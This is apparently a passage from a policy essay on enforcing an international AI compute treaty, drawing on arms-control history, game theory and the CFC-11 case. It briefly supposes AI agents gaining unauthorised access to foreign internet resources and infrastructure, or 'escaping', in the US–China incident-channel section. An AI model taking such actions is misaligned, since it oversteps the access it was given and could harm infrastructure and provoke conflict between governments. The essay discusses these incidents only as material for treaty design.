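In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a missed deadline under their 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more than 740 submarine missile launchers only if it retired an older launcher for each new one. Procedures agreed in 1974 required it to start dismantling the old launchers by the day the new submarine began sea trials, and to finish within four months.

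The Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 land-based launchers by about 1 March 1976 but had finished only eight, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976). American intelligence had noticed the delay, but Soviet officials acknowledged it before Washington raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for compliance questions. They promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until then, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The study counts 41 late launchers, two fewer than the CIA's figures imply.

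The pause in sea trials worked as an interim halt. It kept the shortfall from growing, because each new submarine that went to sea increased the number of old launchers due for dismantling. It also held back the new submarines that were supposed to replace the old launchers. The Americans did not have to find out whether demolition crews had fallen behind or generals had wanted to keep the old missiles longer.

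On 1 June the Soviet Union reported that it had dismantled all 51 launchers. A submarine with 16 launchers began its sea trials early that month.

The Soviet Union had not caught up completely. New submarines raised the number of launchers due for complete dismantling to 67 by early October. The CIA judged that at least 39 met the agreed procedures in full. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but some equipment remained at the sites. Soviet officials had claimed on 28 September that 61 were dismantled. The State Department later called the discrepancies minor because none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

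The 1974 procedures made that judgement possible. Dismantled silos had to stay open for six months so satellites could photograph them, and reactivating one had to take about as long as building a new one. Drafters of an AI treaty will struggle to match this, because a developer who has deleted a model can restore it within hours from a hidden copy.

The Heritage study treated the remaining discrepancies as a sign that the Soviet Union would take small advantages whenever American surveillance seemed to relax. That may have been right, but the leftover equipment had little military value, and the United States had got most of what it wanted without establishing the motive.

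Privacy probably made the Soviet admission easier. The commission could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that this had made exchanges fairly candid and direct, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The executive branch still informed several congressional committees of any specific understandings. The commission's mandate also covered "ambiguous" situations, so a government could ask a question without making an accusation. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) records that negotiators had proposed such a permanent body in 1969 to resolve problems that "would inevitably arise".

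An AI treaty could copy the commission's privacy and mandate, but it would have to work faster. The commission held 15 sessions in about its first seven years. Three months passed between the missed deadline and the announcement that the work was finished, long enough for 10,000 chips to complete almost 80 runs at the MIRI cap.

### How one mistake echoes

Governments might prefer a simpler rule and answer every breach with an equal one. Game theorists study such rules with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

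Tit-for-tat works well until one side makes a mistake. In the table, both countries use it, and country A breaches the treaty by accident in the second round.

| Round | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies |
| 2 | Breaches by mistake | Complies |
| 3 | Complies | Retaliates |
| 4 | Retaliates | Complies |
| 5 | Complies | Retaliates |

From the third round on, each country is only answering the other, and the exchange continues until another error occurs. That error may restore peace, or it may make both countries retaliate at the same time. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Over a very long game, each country complies only half the time, however small the error rate is.

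In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested ways to keep one mistaken defection from setting off repeated retaliation. They ran a computer tournament among dozens of strategies, in which each move had a 1% chance of being switched to its opposite. A generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves about one defection in ten unanswered, did very well against strategies that were not designed for errors.

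Generosity stops an echo of retaliation gradually. If both players forgive 10% of the time, an error leads to nine retaliations on average before one of them lets a breach pass. If they forgive a third of the time, the average falls to two. But too much forgiveness makes cheating worthwhile. In the usual illustrative scoring, each player gets 3 when both comply, while a lone violator gets 5 and its victim gets 0. A player who cheats once gains 2, then loses 3 if the other retaliates. Cheating therefore raises a player's expected score if the other forgives more than a third of breaches.

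Wu and Axelrod found that a contrite version did even better once the other strategies had also adapted to errors. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the retaliation without answering it. In the table, country A would comply in the fourth round, ending the quarrel. A country that defected on purpose would still suffer the retaliation, so contrition does not invite exploitation as generosity can. They also tested Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. It coped poorly with some opponents, and a player who always defects can exploit it in every other round.

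Soviet conduct in 1976 was close to contrition. Moscow admitted the delay, accepted the pause in sea trials and did not retaliate.

Contrition requires both sides to agree about who made the mistake. If country B's monitors wrongly report a breach by country A and B retaliates, A has nothing to be contrite about. It sees the retaliation as an unprovoked breach and responds in kind, which restarts the cycle of retaliation. This is a realistic danger, since American officials repeatedly used faulty estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of testing bombs above the 150-kiloton limit. The risk of such errors is a strong reason to put clarification and inspection before any retaliation, because they give both governments the same record of what happened.

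### Penalties when nobody has cheated

A treaty cannot excuse every breach that looks like an accident. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that a rival has cheated or that demand has fallen.

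In their model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, and return to the agreement after a fixed time. This threat deters every firm from cheating, so price wars happen only when demand falls, and the firms know this. They still fight them, because if they stopped punishing low prices, each firm would gain by cheating and blaming demand.

The same reasoning applies to a treaty whose monitors cannot tell mistakes from cheating. Suppose an alarm goes off in 5% of years when a government complies and in 50% of years when it cheats, and that cheating gains it 1 unit a year. Cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 45 percentage points, so the penalty must be greater than about 2.2 units to deter it. A government that always complies will then lose an average of about 0.11 units a year to undeserved penalties. If a quick inspection reduced false alarms to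 0.5% of years and still caught half of the cheating, a penalty of just over 2 units would be enough, and the compliant government would lose about 0.01 units a year.

Firms in the model cannot inspect each other's factories, whereas parties to a treaty can investigate. Even so, a treaty needs some consequences that apply without a finding on intent. It could require every violator to give up the AI model it trained and lose computation from its next run, as suggested earlier for small overruns. An honest government would find this annoying but tolerable. Sanctions, the loss of chips and other severe penalties could wait for evidence that the breach was deliberate.

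Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that commits a wrongful act must stop it and make reparation for the injury, whatever its intent. The injured state may take countermeasures, such as suspending one of its own obligations, to make the other state comply. These should be reversible and may not involve force.

### Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft

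Article XI of the MIRI draft covers questions and accusations. A government that suspects a breach notifies the other government, the head of the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can gather documents, hold closed technical meetings or order an inspection. Once it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

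Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and cut its limit for an explanation from ten days to five. They hope the deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone. The same procedure appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, with the caveat that even five days may be too long.

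Most of Article XI works well for accidents, because it begins with a private question and lets the Council choose a mild remedy. But the listed restrictions come only after a finding, and there is no interim halt. A developer with 10,000 chips could complete four runs at the cap before the explanation was due. The draft relies on inspectors inside declared data centres to prevent this, so Article XI matters most for clusters that nobody is watching. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips needs 12 days to reach the cap, which leaves a week to respond after the explanation is due.

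The inspection rules are weaker. Under Article X, the host country must grant access within 24 hours of the Council calling a challenge inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, though that would not stop someone from sending weights over a network. A country may have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection.

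If the accused government blocks the inquiry, the others may turn to Article XII. It allows a state to take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions could include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

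To contain the consequences, the article also requires the attacking state to publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and forbids it to use the action to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

Article XII covers activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence, so whether it applies depends on purpose. It would not cover an 8% overrun caused by a lost count, but it would cover a private laboratory's secret pursuit of superintelligence, even if the laboratory's government knew nothing and the breach was accidental by the definition used here. Article XII does not guarantee that government time to find the laboratory and stop it. An ordinary project that produced a dangerous system by mistake might not count as "aimed at" superintelligence,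 although the danger would be just as great.

Force is also the hardest response to correct. The Council can find afterwards that a strike was unnecessary and punish the state that launched it, but by then people may be dead and the country attacked may have struck back. A country is least likely to keep its promise not to take reprisals when it believes it was innocent. Scher and colleagues base the article on the right of self-defence, which the UN Charter recognises "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that a training run is an armed attack, and states outside the treaty would not have agreed to treat it as one.

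### What the US–China channel could do

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 covers only notification and clarification. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's account of the Shenzhen summit later in November pledged greater cooperation on AI.

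Specialists who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds for using it. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, but Triolo's would let governments exchange warnings before anyone was hurt and give their staff practice on minor cases. Sisson said an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

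The channel would be most valuable after an accident, because the government responsible would want the other side to know the truth. But it would have difficulty being believed, since a deliberate attacker would send the same reassuring message. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would show that it was not carrying out an attack.

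Actions the victim can check would be more convincing than assurances. The sender's first message could list the agents' accounts and network addresses so that the victim could block them. The sender could shut the agents down, and the victim would see the intrusion stop. The sender could also preserve its logs and give the victim a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would reveal any later change. An attacker could do all this too, but it would give up the access it had gained.

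A government may not know at first that its own companies are responsible, as the Hugging Face case showed. It could reply that officials are checking and say when it will send its next message, rather than immediately deny responsibility, while its laboratories pause any tests that could explain the intrusion. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, and people who could order such a pause would be even more useful.

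He also thinks it could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. A report about an escaped agent may reveal what the agent can do and which defences it defeated. The privacy rule of the 1970s commission would help keep such reports from the public, but it would not stop the receiving government from learning those secrets.

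### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would restrain one another even without a treaty, because rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could spy on a project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its computers or power supply and, at the extreme, bomb its data centres.

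In their account, a rival has reason to act because the project might succeed and give its owner overwhelming power, or because the owner might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Neither reason depends on bad intent, so an accidental breach of a compute limit could provoke sabotage just as a deliberate one could. MAIM does not require the rival to ask about the breach first, and a rival planning covert sabotage would avoid asking because the question would reveal what it knew.

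Covert sabotage is also hard to answer with tit-for-tat, because large training runs often break down by accident. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A careful saboteur could make an attack look like one of these faults. A government that expected sabotage might also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate, and the rival would take that as an unprovoked attack.

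Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the danger of escalation. They recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and make projects more transparent to rivals. These measures would reduce the harm from a mistake. Of these, transparency would help an honest government most, because its rivals could see that a run was about to stop. But states that exchange that much information already have much of what they would need for an agreement on interim halts.

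### The danger of waiting for proof

Supporters of early action can reply that a few unjust penalties, or even an unjust strike, would be a small price for preventing a catastrophe. A simple calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose a mistaken strike does harm C, and a strike on a real and dangerous project prevents a larger net harm H. Striking at once is better than doing nothing if the chance that the project is real is greater than

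C ÷ (C + H)

If the two harms are equal, a response is justified only when the breach is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. If H is 99 times C, a 1% chance that it is deliberate is enough. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of human extinction is unacceptable, and anyone who thinks a forbidden project carries such a risk will set H very high.

The argument fails when H is very large relative to C. By the same formula, a government that thought H was 1,000 times C would strike whenever the chance of a real breach was above 0.1%. In the example with 500 sites, every automatic alarm would pass that test, so the government would attack about 365 honest sites for each real breach. Scher and colleagues do not propose anything like this, since they want force only as a last resort.

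The calculation also leaves out the option of halting the run before investigating. While inspectors can see that the run is halted, waiting adds almost no danger. An immediate strike would then prevent almost no extra harm, so there is little reason to strike before the inquiry ends. The parties can take the ten days that re-running the work and visiting the site took in the earlier example.

Waiting is dangerous when nobody can confirm the halt, so a government that refuses to halt or expels the inspectors removes the justification for waiting. It may have an innocent reason, such as a secret military program on the same machines, but it could still offer to switch off the whole site, and inspectors could confirm from outside that the site was drawing no power. If it refuses that too, other governments have good grounds for sanctions or stronger pressure without proof of why the original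 breach happened, because they would be responding to the refusal, which the government certainly knows about.

The parties would have to agree on this sequence in advance. With 100,000 chips, a developer could reach the illustrative danger level of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. Waiting five days for an explanation would use up more than 40% of that time before anyone had asked for an inspection.

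## Is early detection the main way to limit the harm?

A halt can limit the harm from a breach only if somebody notices the breach first. It is tempting to conclude that early detection is the best protection a treaty can offer, but that depends on four claims:

1. The longer a breach lasts, the more harm it does.
2. Governments can speed up detection more easily than they can strengthen other safeguards.
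3. When the other parties detect a breach, they act on it.
4. Their action can still stop or reverse the harm.

Early detection could also prevent some breaches. A government that expects to be caught quickly has less to gain from cheating, so it may never start.

### How soon is soon enough to deter

Suppose a government gains R in each period in which it complies. If it cheats, it gains T in each period until the others detect the breach, which takes k periods. After that it gains only P, because they have punished it or abandoned the treaty. The government gives the next period a weight of d, a number between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. Complying for ever is then worth

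R + Rd + Rd² + … = R ÷ (1 − d)

and cheating is worth

[T × (1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ] ÷ (1 − d)

Cheating does not pay if complying is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The usual illustrative payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma are T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which make the right-hand side 0.5. Detection within 68 weeks is then enough to deter the government if d is 0.99 a week, but detection must come within six weeks if d is 0.9.

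A weekly discount factor d of 0.99 compounds to about 0.59 over a year, while a government with a weekly d of 0.9 gives next year almost no weight. A leader who expects to lose power within months might discount the future that steeply. So might a government that sees a 10% chance each week that the AI race will end, because d can also represent the chance that there will be a next period. Detection therefore has to be faster when a decisive breakthrough seems closer.

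The formula assumes that detection always takes exactly k periods. If monitors have the same chance of detecting the breach every week, a chance of about 1% a week is enough to deter the first government, and 11% is enough to deter the second. Detection would then take an average of 99 weeks for the first and nine weeks for the second. These averages are longer than the fixed limits because a government that cannot predict the date has to allow for discovery in the first week.

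This is a simple case of a folk theorem, a result in game theory showing that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a version of the theorem always holds for two players, even when they discount the future. The formula doesn't cover accidents, though, because an operator who miscounts chips hasn't compared the payoff from cheating (T) with the payoff from cooperating (R).

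### When a day saved matters

The harm from an AI breach may come all at once, when a training run reaches a certain danger level. With 10,000 chips, a run would reach the illustrative level of 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days. If a response takes 20 days, cutting detection time from 60 days to 30 would prevent no harm, because either leaves enough time to respond. Cutting detection time from 110 days to 80 would prevent all the harm. With 100,000 chips, the run would reach the danger level in 12 days, and neither improvement would help.

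However, nobody knows where the danger level is, so every day saved has some value. If the run were equally likely to become dangerous on any of the first 116 days, each day saved would reduce the chance of acting too late by about 0.9 percentage points.

A harder case is a single breach that wins a decisive lead. The violator could then ignore any punishment, so the deterrence formula no longer applies. Deterrence then depends on the chance that the others stop the project in time. With d at 0.99 a week, complying for ever is worth 300 in the units above, and being punished for ever is worth 100. If a decisive lead is worth 1,000, the government will cheat unless it sees at least a 78% chance of being stopped. If the lead is worth 10,000, the required chance rises to 98%.

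Researchers at MIRI would reply that cheating would not secure a lead, since nobody could control the superintelligence that was supposed to provide it. A government that believed this would not be tempted to cheat, but the treaty also has to restrain governments that do not believe it, which are the most likely to break it.

### The price of being watched

Governments could detect most breaches quickly if they let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments usually refuse because inspectors who check that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

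In the model, one state can secretly arm and another can monitor it. An invented example without discounting shows the calculation. In each period, a secret attempt to arm reduces the state's payoff by 1 unit and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 50 units more to the state than being punished, so the attempt has an expected gain of 4 units before counting the loss of the deal. The deal is worth 10 units more than being punished. The state loses those 10 units if it succeeds, because the new weapon reveals the breach, or if monitors detect a failed attempt.

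If monitors detect 30% of failed attempts, the state has a 37% chance of losing the 10 units. Its expected loss is 3.7, so cheating is worthwhile. Monitors need to detect about a third of failed attempts to change that. If the state can't safely grant enough access for them to detect more than a quarter, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Investigators would normally treat this as a sign of guilt, but Iraq did it because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden weapons before, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies concluded almost entirely by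 presumption that the programmes continued, and the failure to settle the matter contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which Coe and Vaynman say spies could reliably monitor. But Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. Spying may have made an agreement possible while missing too many violations to enforce it.

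Like those warships, large computing clusters are hard to hide. But as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to limit one without the other. An article in War on the Rocks illustrates their argument with a fermenter that could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. One AI cluster might likewise serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. The article proposes that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

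Coe and Vaynman also have an answer to the problem of a decisive lead. In their model, if monitoring exposes no other secrets, states can always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. If monitors would notice a breach at once, a government that broke the deal would be in the same position as if there had never been one. It would start arming, and its rival would know and respond at the usual speed. The deal makes neither side weaker and saves both the cost of an arms race.

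This is a good reason to sign a treaty, but a weaker reason to expect it to prevent a catastrophe, because an outcome no worse than an unrestricted race could still be disastrous. The model also assumes that an attempt makes only modest progress in each period and that monitors never raise false alarms. The first assumption is doubtful for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the record of false accusations in arms control contradicts the second.

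### When faster reports weaken a treaty

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that faster reporting can make cooperation harder when partners cannot observe each other's conduct perfectly. This happens when the partners are already patient, even though greater patience always helps them cooperate. If monitoring were perfect, faster reporting would have the same effect as making the partners more patient.

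The earlier example of yearly alarms can show why. The alarm went off in 5% of years when a government complied and in 50% when it cheated. A penalty of about 2.2 units per alarm was enough to cancel the 1 unit gained by cheating, but an honest government lost an average of 0.11 units a year to false alarms.

Now suppose that monitors report every two years, and the parties punish only if the alarm went off in both years. An honest government has a 0.25% chance of an undeserved penalty in each two-year period. Cheating in one of the years raises the chance to 2.5%, so a penalty of about 44 units is enough to deter it. The honest government still loses an average of 0.11 units, but over two years instead of one, so waiting halves its average yearly loss from false alarms.

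This works only if the government does not learn the first year's result early. If it knew that the first year had passed without an alarm, it could cheat in the second without risking a penalty.

The result is a weaker objection to early detection than it seems. The slower scheme needs a penalty 20 times as large, and it lets a breach continue in the meantime. The partners in the model can only punish each other, whereas a treaty could require runs to halt immediately and base penalties on a longer record. The halt and the penalties would not be completely separate, because a government that saw no halt could guess that there had been no alarm. Better evidence avoids the problem. In the earlier example, the quick inspection left the honest government with a far smaller loss than waiting two years would.

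Levine and colleagues (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, found that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation despite noisy evidence if the evidence left by one player's cheating differs statistically from that left by another's. For an AI treaty, this means that monitors should work on identifying who committed a breach as well as on detecting it sooner.

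### After detection, what?

Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government from a violation unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the same case in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought the injured country might avoid a confrontation to protect policies it cared about more. If it did respond, it might only restore the military balance that existed before the agreement. A country that cheated could then reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it would gain if it went undetected and be no worse off if it was caught.

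The deterrence formula gives the same result. If a violator is as well off after detection as it was while complying, P equals R and the right-hand side becomes 1. Because d is below 1, no detection delay is short enough to deter cheating, and the violator gains from every period in which it cheats. Iklé concluded that the injured countries must be visibly ready to go beyond restoration, which would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

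A government's chance of stopping a breach is the chance of detecting it in time, multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts and the chance that the action works. If these are 90%, 50% and 60%, the government has a 27% chance of stopping the breach. Perfect detection would raise that to only 30%, while raising the chance of action from 50% to 80% would bring it to 43%.

Roberts describes two reasons governments may fail to act. A breach of a treaty with many parties may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments may also distrust the evidence. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and that failure made later American accusations harder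 to believe. Roberts adds that doubting the evidence can be a convenient excuse for not imposing penalties.

The American National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control in general, makes the harsher criticism that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. But the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaches, sometimes wrongly, so reluctance to accuse cannot be the whole problem, and acting effectively on accusations has been harder than making them.

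Detection has sometimes led to results, but slowly. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the deal limiting the programme came in 2015, after years of inspections, sanctions and negotiations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also describes a case in which detection did not help and may have made matters worse. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia was not complying with New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could now check whether the other did.

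### A banned gas and a banned missile

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once used to make insulating foam, by 2010. After 2012, its concentration in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly than it should have. Scientists reported this in May 2018, at least five years after the change began, and at first could say only that some of the gas might be coming from eastern Asia, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019).

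Finding the source took another year. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from monitoring stations around the world. Those at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded the increase, and computer models of the wind traced it mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from the region had more than doubled, an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, according to the researchers' article in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. This explained at least 40–60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from places too far from any station.

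The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, tested foam from three Chinese companies and found CFC-11 in every sample. China was still disputing the findings in June 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), and its own inspections in 2018 and 2019 found only small amounts of illegal production. Global CFC-11 emissions fell anyway. They averaged about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–12 and 69,000 in 2014–18, then dropped to 52,000 in 2019. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) announced the studies that documented the decline.

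This case supports most of the argument for early detection. Each extra year of production added to the damage. Atmospheric scientists estimated that continued production could have added 300 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air by 2100, compared with less than 60 if the decline lasted. Air samples could not show whether the Chinese government had known about the factories, but the response did not depend on proving this either way.

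It is less clear that detection caused the decline. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, date the fall in production to 2017–18, so it may have begun before the public report. They say the world avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer, "perhaps owing to timely reporting" and later action by Chinese industry and government. Some of the harm also could not be undone. Foam made during the breach still contains CFC-11, and up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas remained in eastern China in 2019 than before 2013. It will leak out for years. Similarly, copies of a forbidden AI model could remain in use after inspectors had stopped the training.

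The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the opposite outcome. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and kept the missile. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2019, when it withdrew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several that governments have abandoned.

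*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations, including the development of a banned missile. But in the INF dispute, Russia still had the missile after it was detected, and its opponent kept observing the treaty for five years, so in the formula's terms P stayed close to T.

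The motives were probably different. Foam makers could use other chemicals, and the Chinese government had little reason to defend illegal factories that embarrassed it abroad, whereas the Russian government wanted its missile. If this difference explains the two outcomes, early detection works best on breaches that a government does not much mind ending, which would include most accidents, and worst on breaches that a government has chosen and values, unless other countries can stop them directly.

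### What other safeguards could add

A treaty can also deter cheating by making compliance more rewarding, cheating less profitable or penalties harsher. The table applies the deterrence formula to each of these changes, using illustrative numbers. The longer the permitted detection time, the slower monitoring can be while still deterring a breach.

| Change | Detection needed within, if d is 0.99 a week | If d is 0.9 a week |
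|---|---|---|
| None (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) | 68 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Complying pays more (R = 4) | 137 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Cheating pays less (T = 4) | 109 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Harsher penalty (P = −5) | 160 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Weaker penalty (P = 2.5) | 22 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Cheating pays much more (T = 20) | 11 weeks | 1 week |

Raising the reward for compliance from 3 to 4 deters cheating about as much as halving the detection time. Wasil and colleagues note that nuclear and chemical treaty bodies already reward members by helping them use the technology peacefully. Members of an AI treaty could share access to safe models or their uses. A government that cheats would then lose something even if nobody is willing to impose sanctions. But the benefits have to last. Iran stopped observing some of its nuclear limits after renewed American sanctions took away what it had gained.

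Harsher penalties look best in the table, but only on the assumption that somebody will impose them. If governments threaten a penalty but don't impose it, P stays the same. Penalties also do little about accidents beyond encouraging people to be careful.

Limits on the number of chips give the parties more time. If monitors need 30 days to notice a run, even perfect monitoring would save only those 30 days. Reducing a cluster from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would add 104 days before a run reached the illustrative danger level, and it would slow accidental breaches as much as deliberate ones. Counting chips is also easier than proving what they compute. For declared clusters, this weighs against the claim that detection is the easiest safeguard to improve.

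Chip limits would require owners to give up or dismantle expensive hardware that they could be using lawfully, and better algorithms would steadily reduce the benefit. The limits would also do little to slow research. Early evidence suggests that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent advances in AI algorithms with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide.

Technical barriers, such as the chip locks described earlier, could prevent a breach without anyone having to detect it or decide how to respond. They would stop a careless engineer as reliably as a dishonest one, but they would not stop a state that could defeat the locks or had enough older chips.

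Most of these safeguards still depend on detection. Governments cannot withdraw a benefit or impose a penalty until they know about a breach, and a limit on chips does little if nobody looks for hidden ones. Baker argues that weak monitoring deters fewer violators, makes others more likely to cheat first out of fear, and leaves less chance of stopping those who do. He recommends starting with a limited system that has the legal authority to expand, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

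How much a treaty should spend on faster detection therefore depends on the cluster's size and whether it is declared. A declared site with 100,000 chips could reach the illustrative danger level before governments had finished discussing an alarm, so an automatic stop or a smaller site would protect the other parties better than a quicker report. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach that level. Limits on declared chips would not apply to it and its owners would have removed any locks, so finding it a year sooner would give the other parties another year to shut it down.
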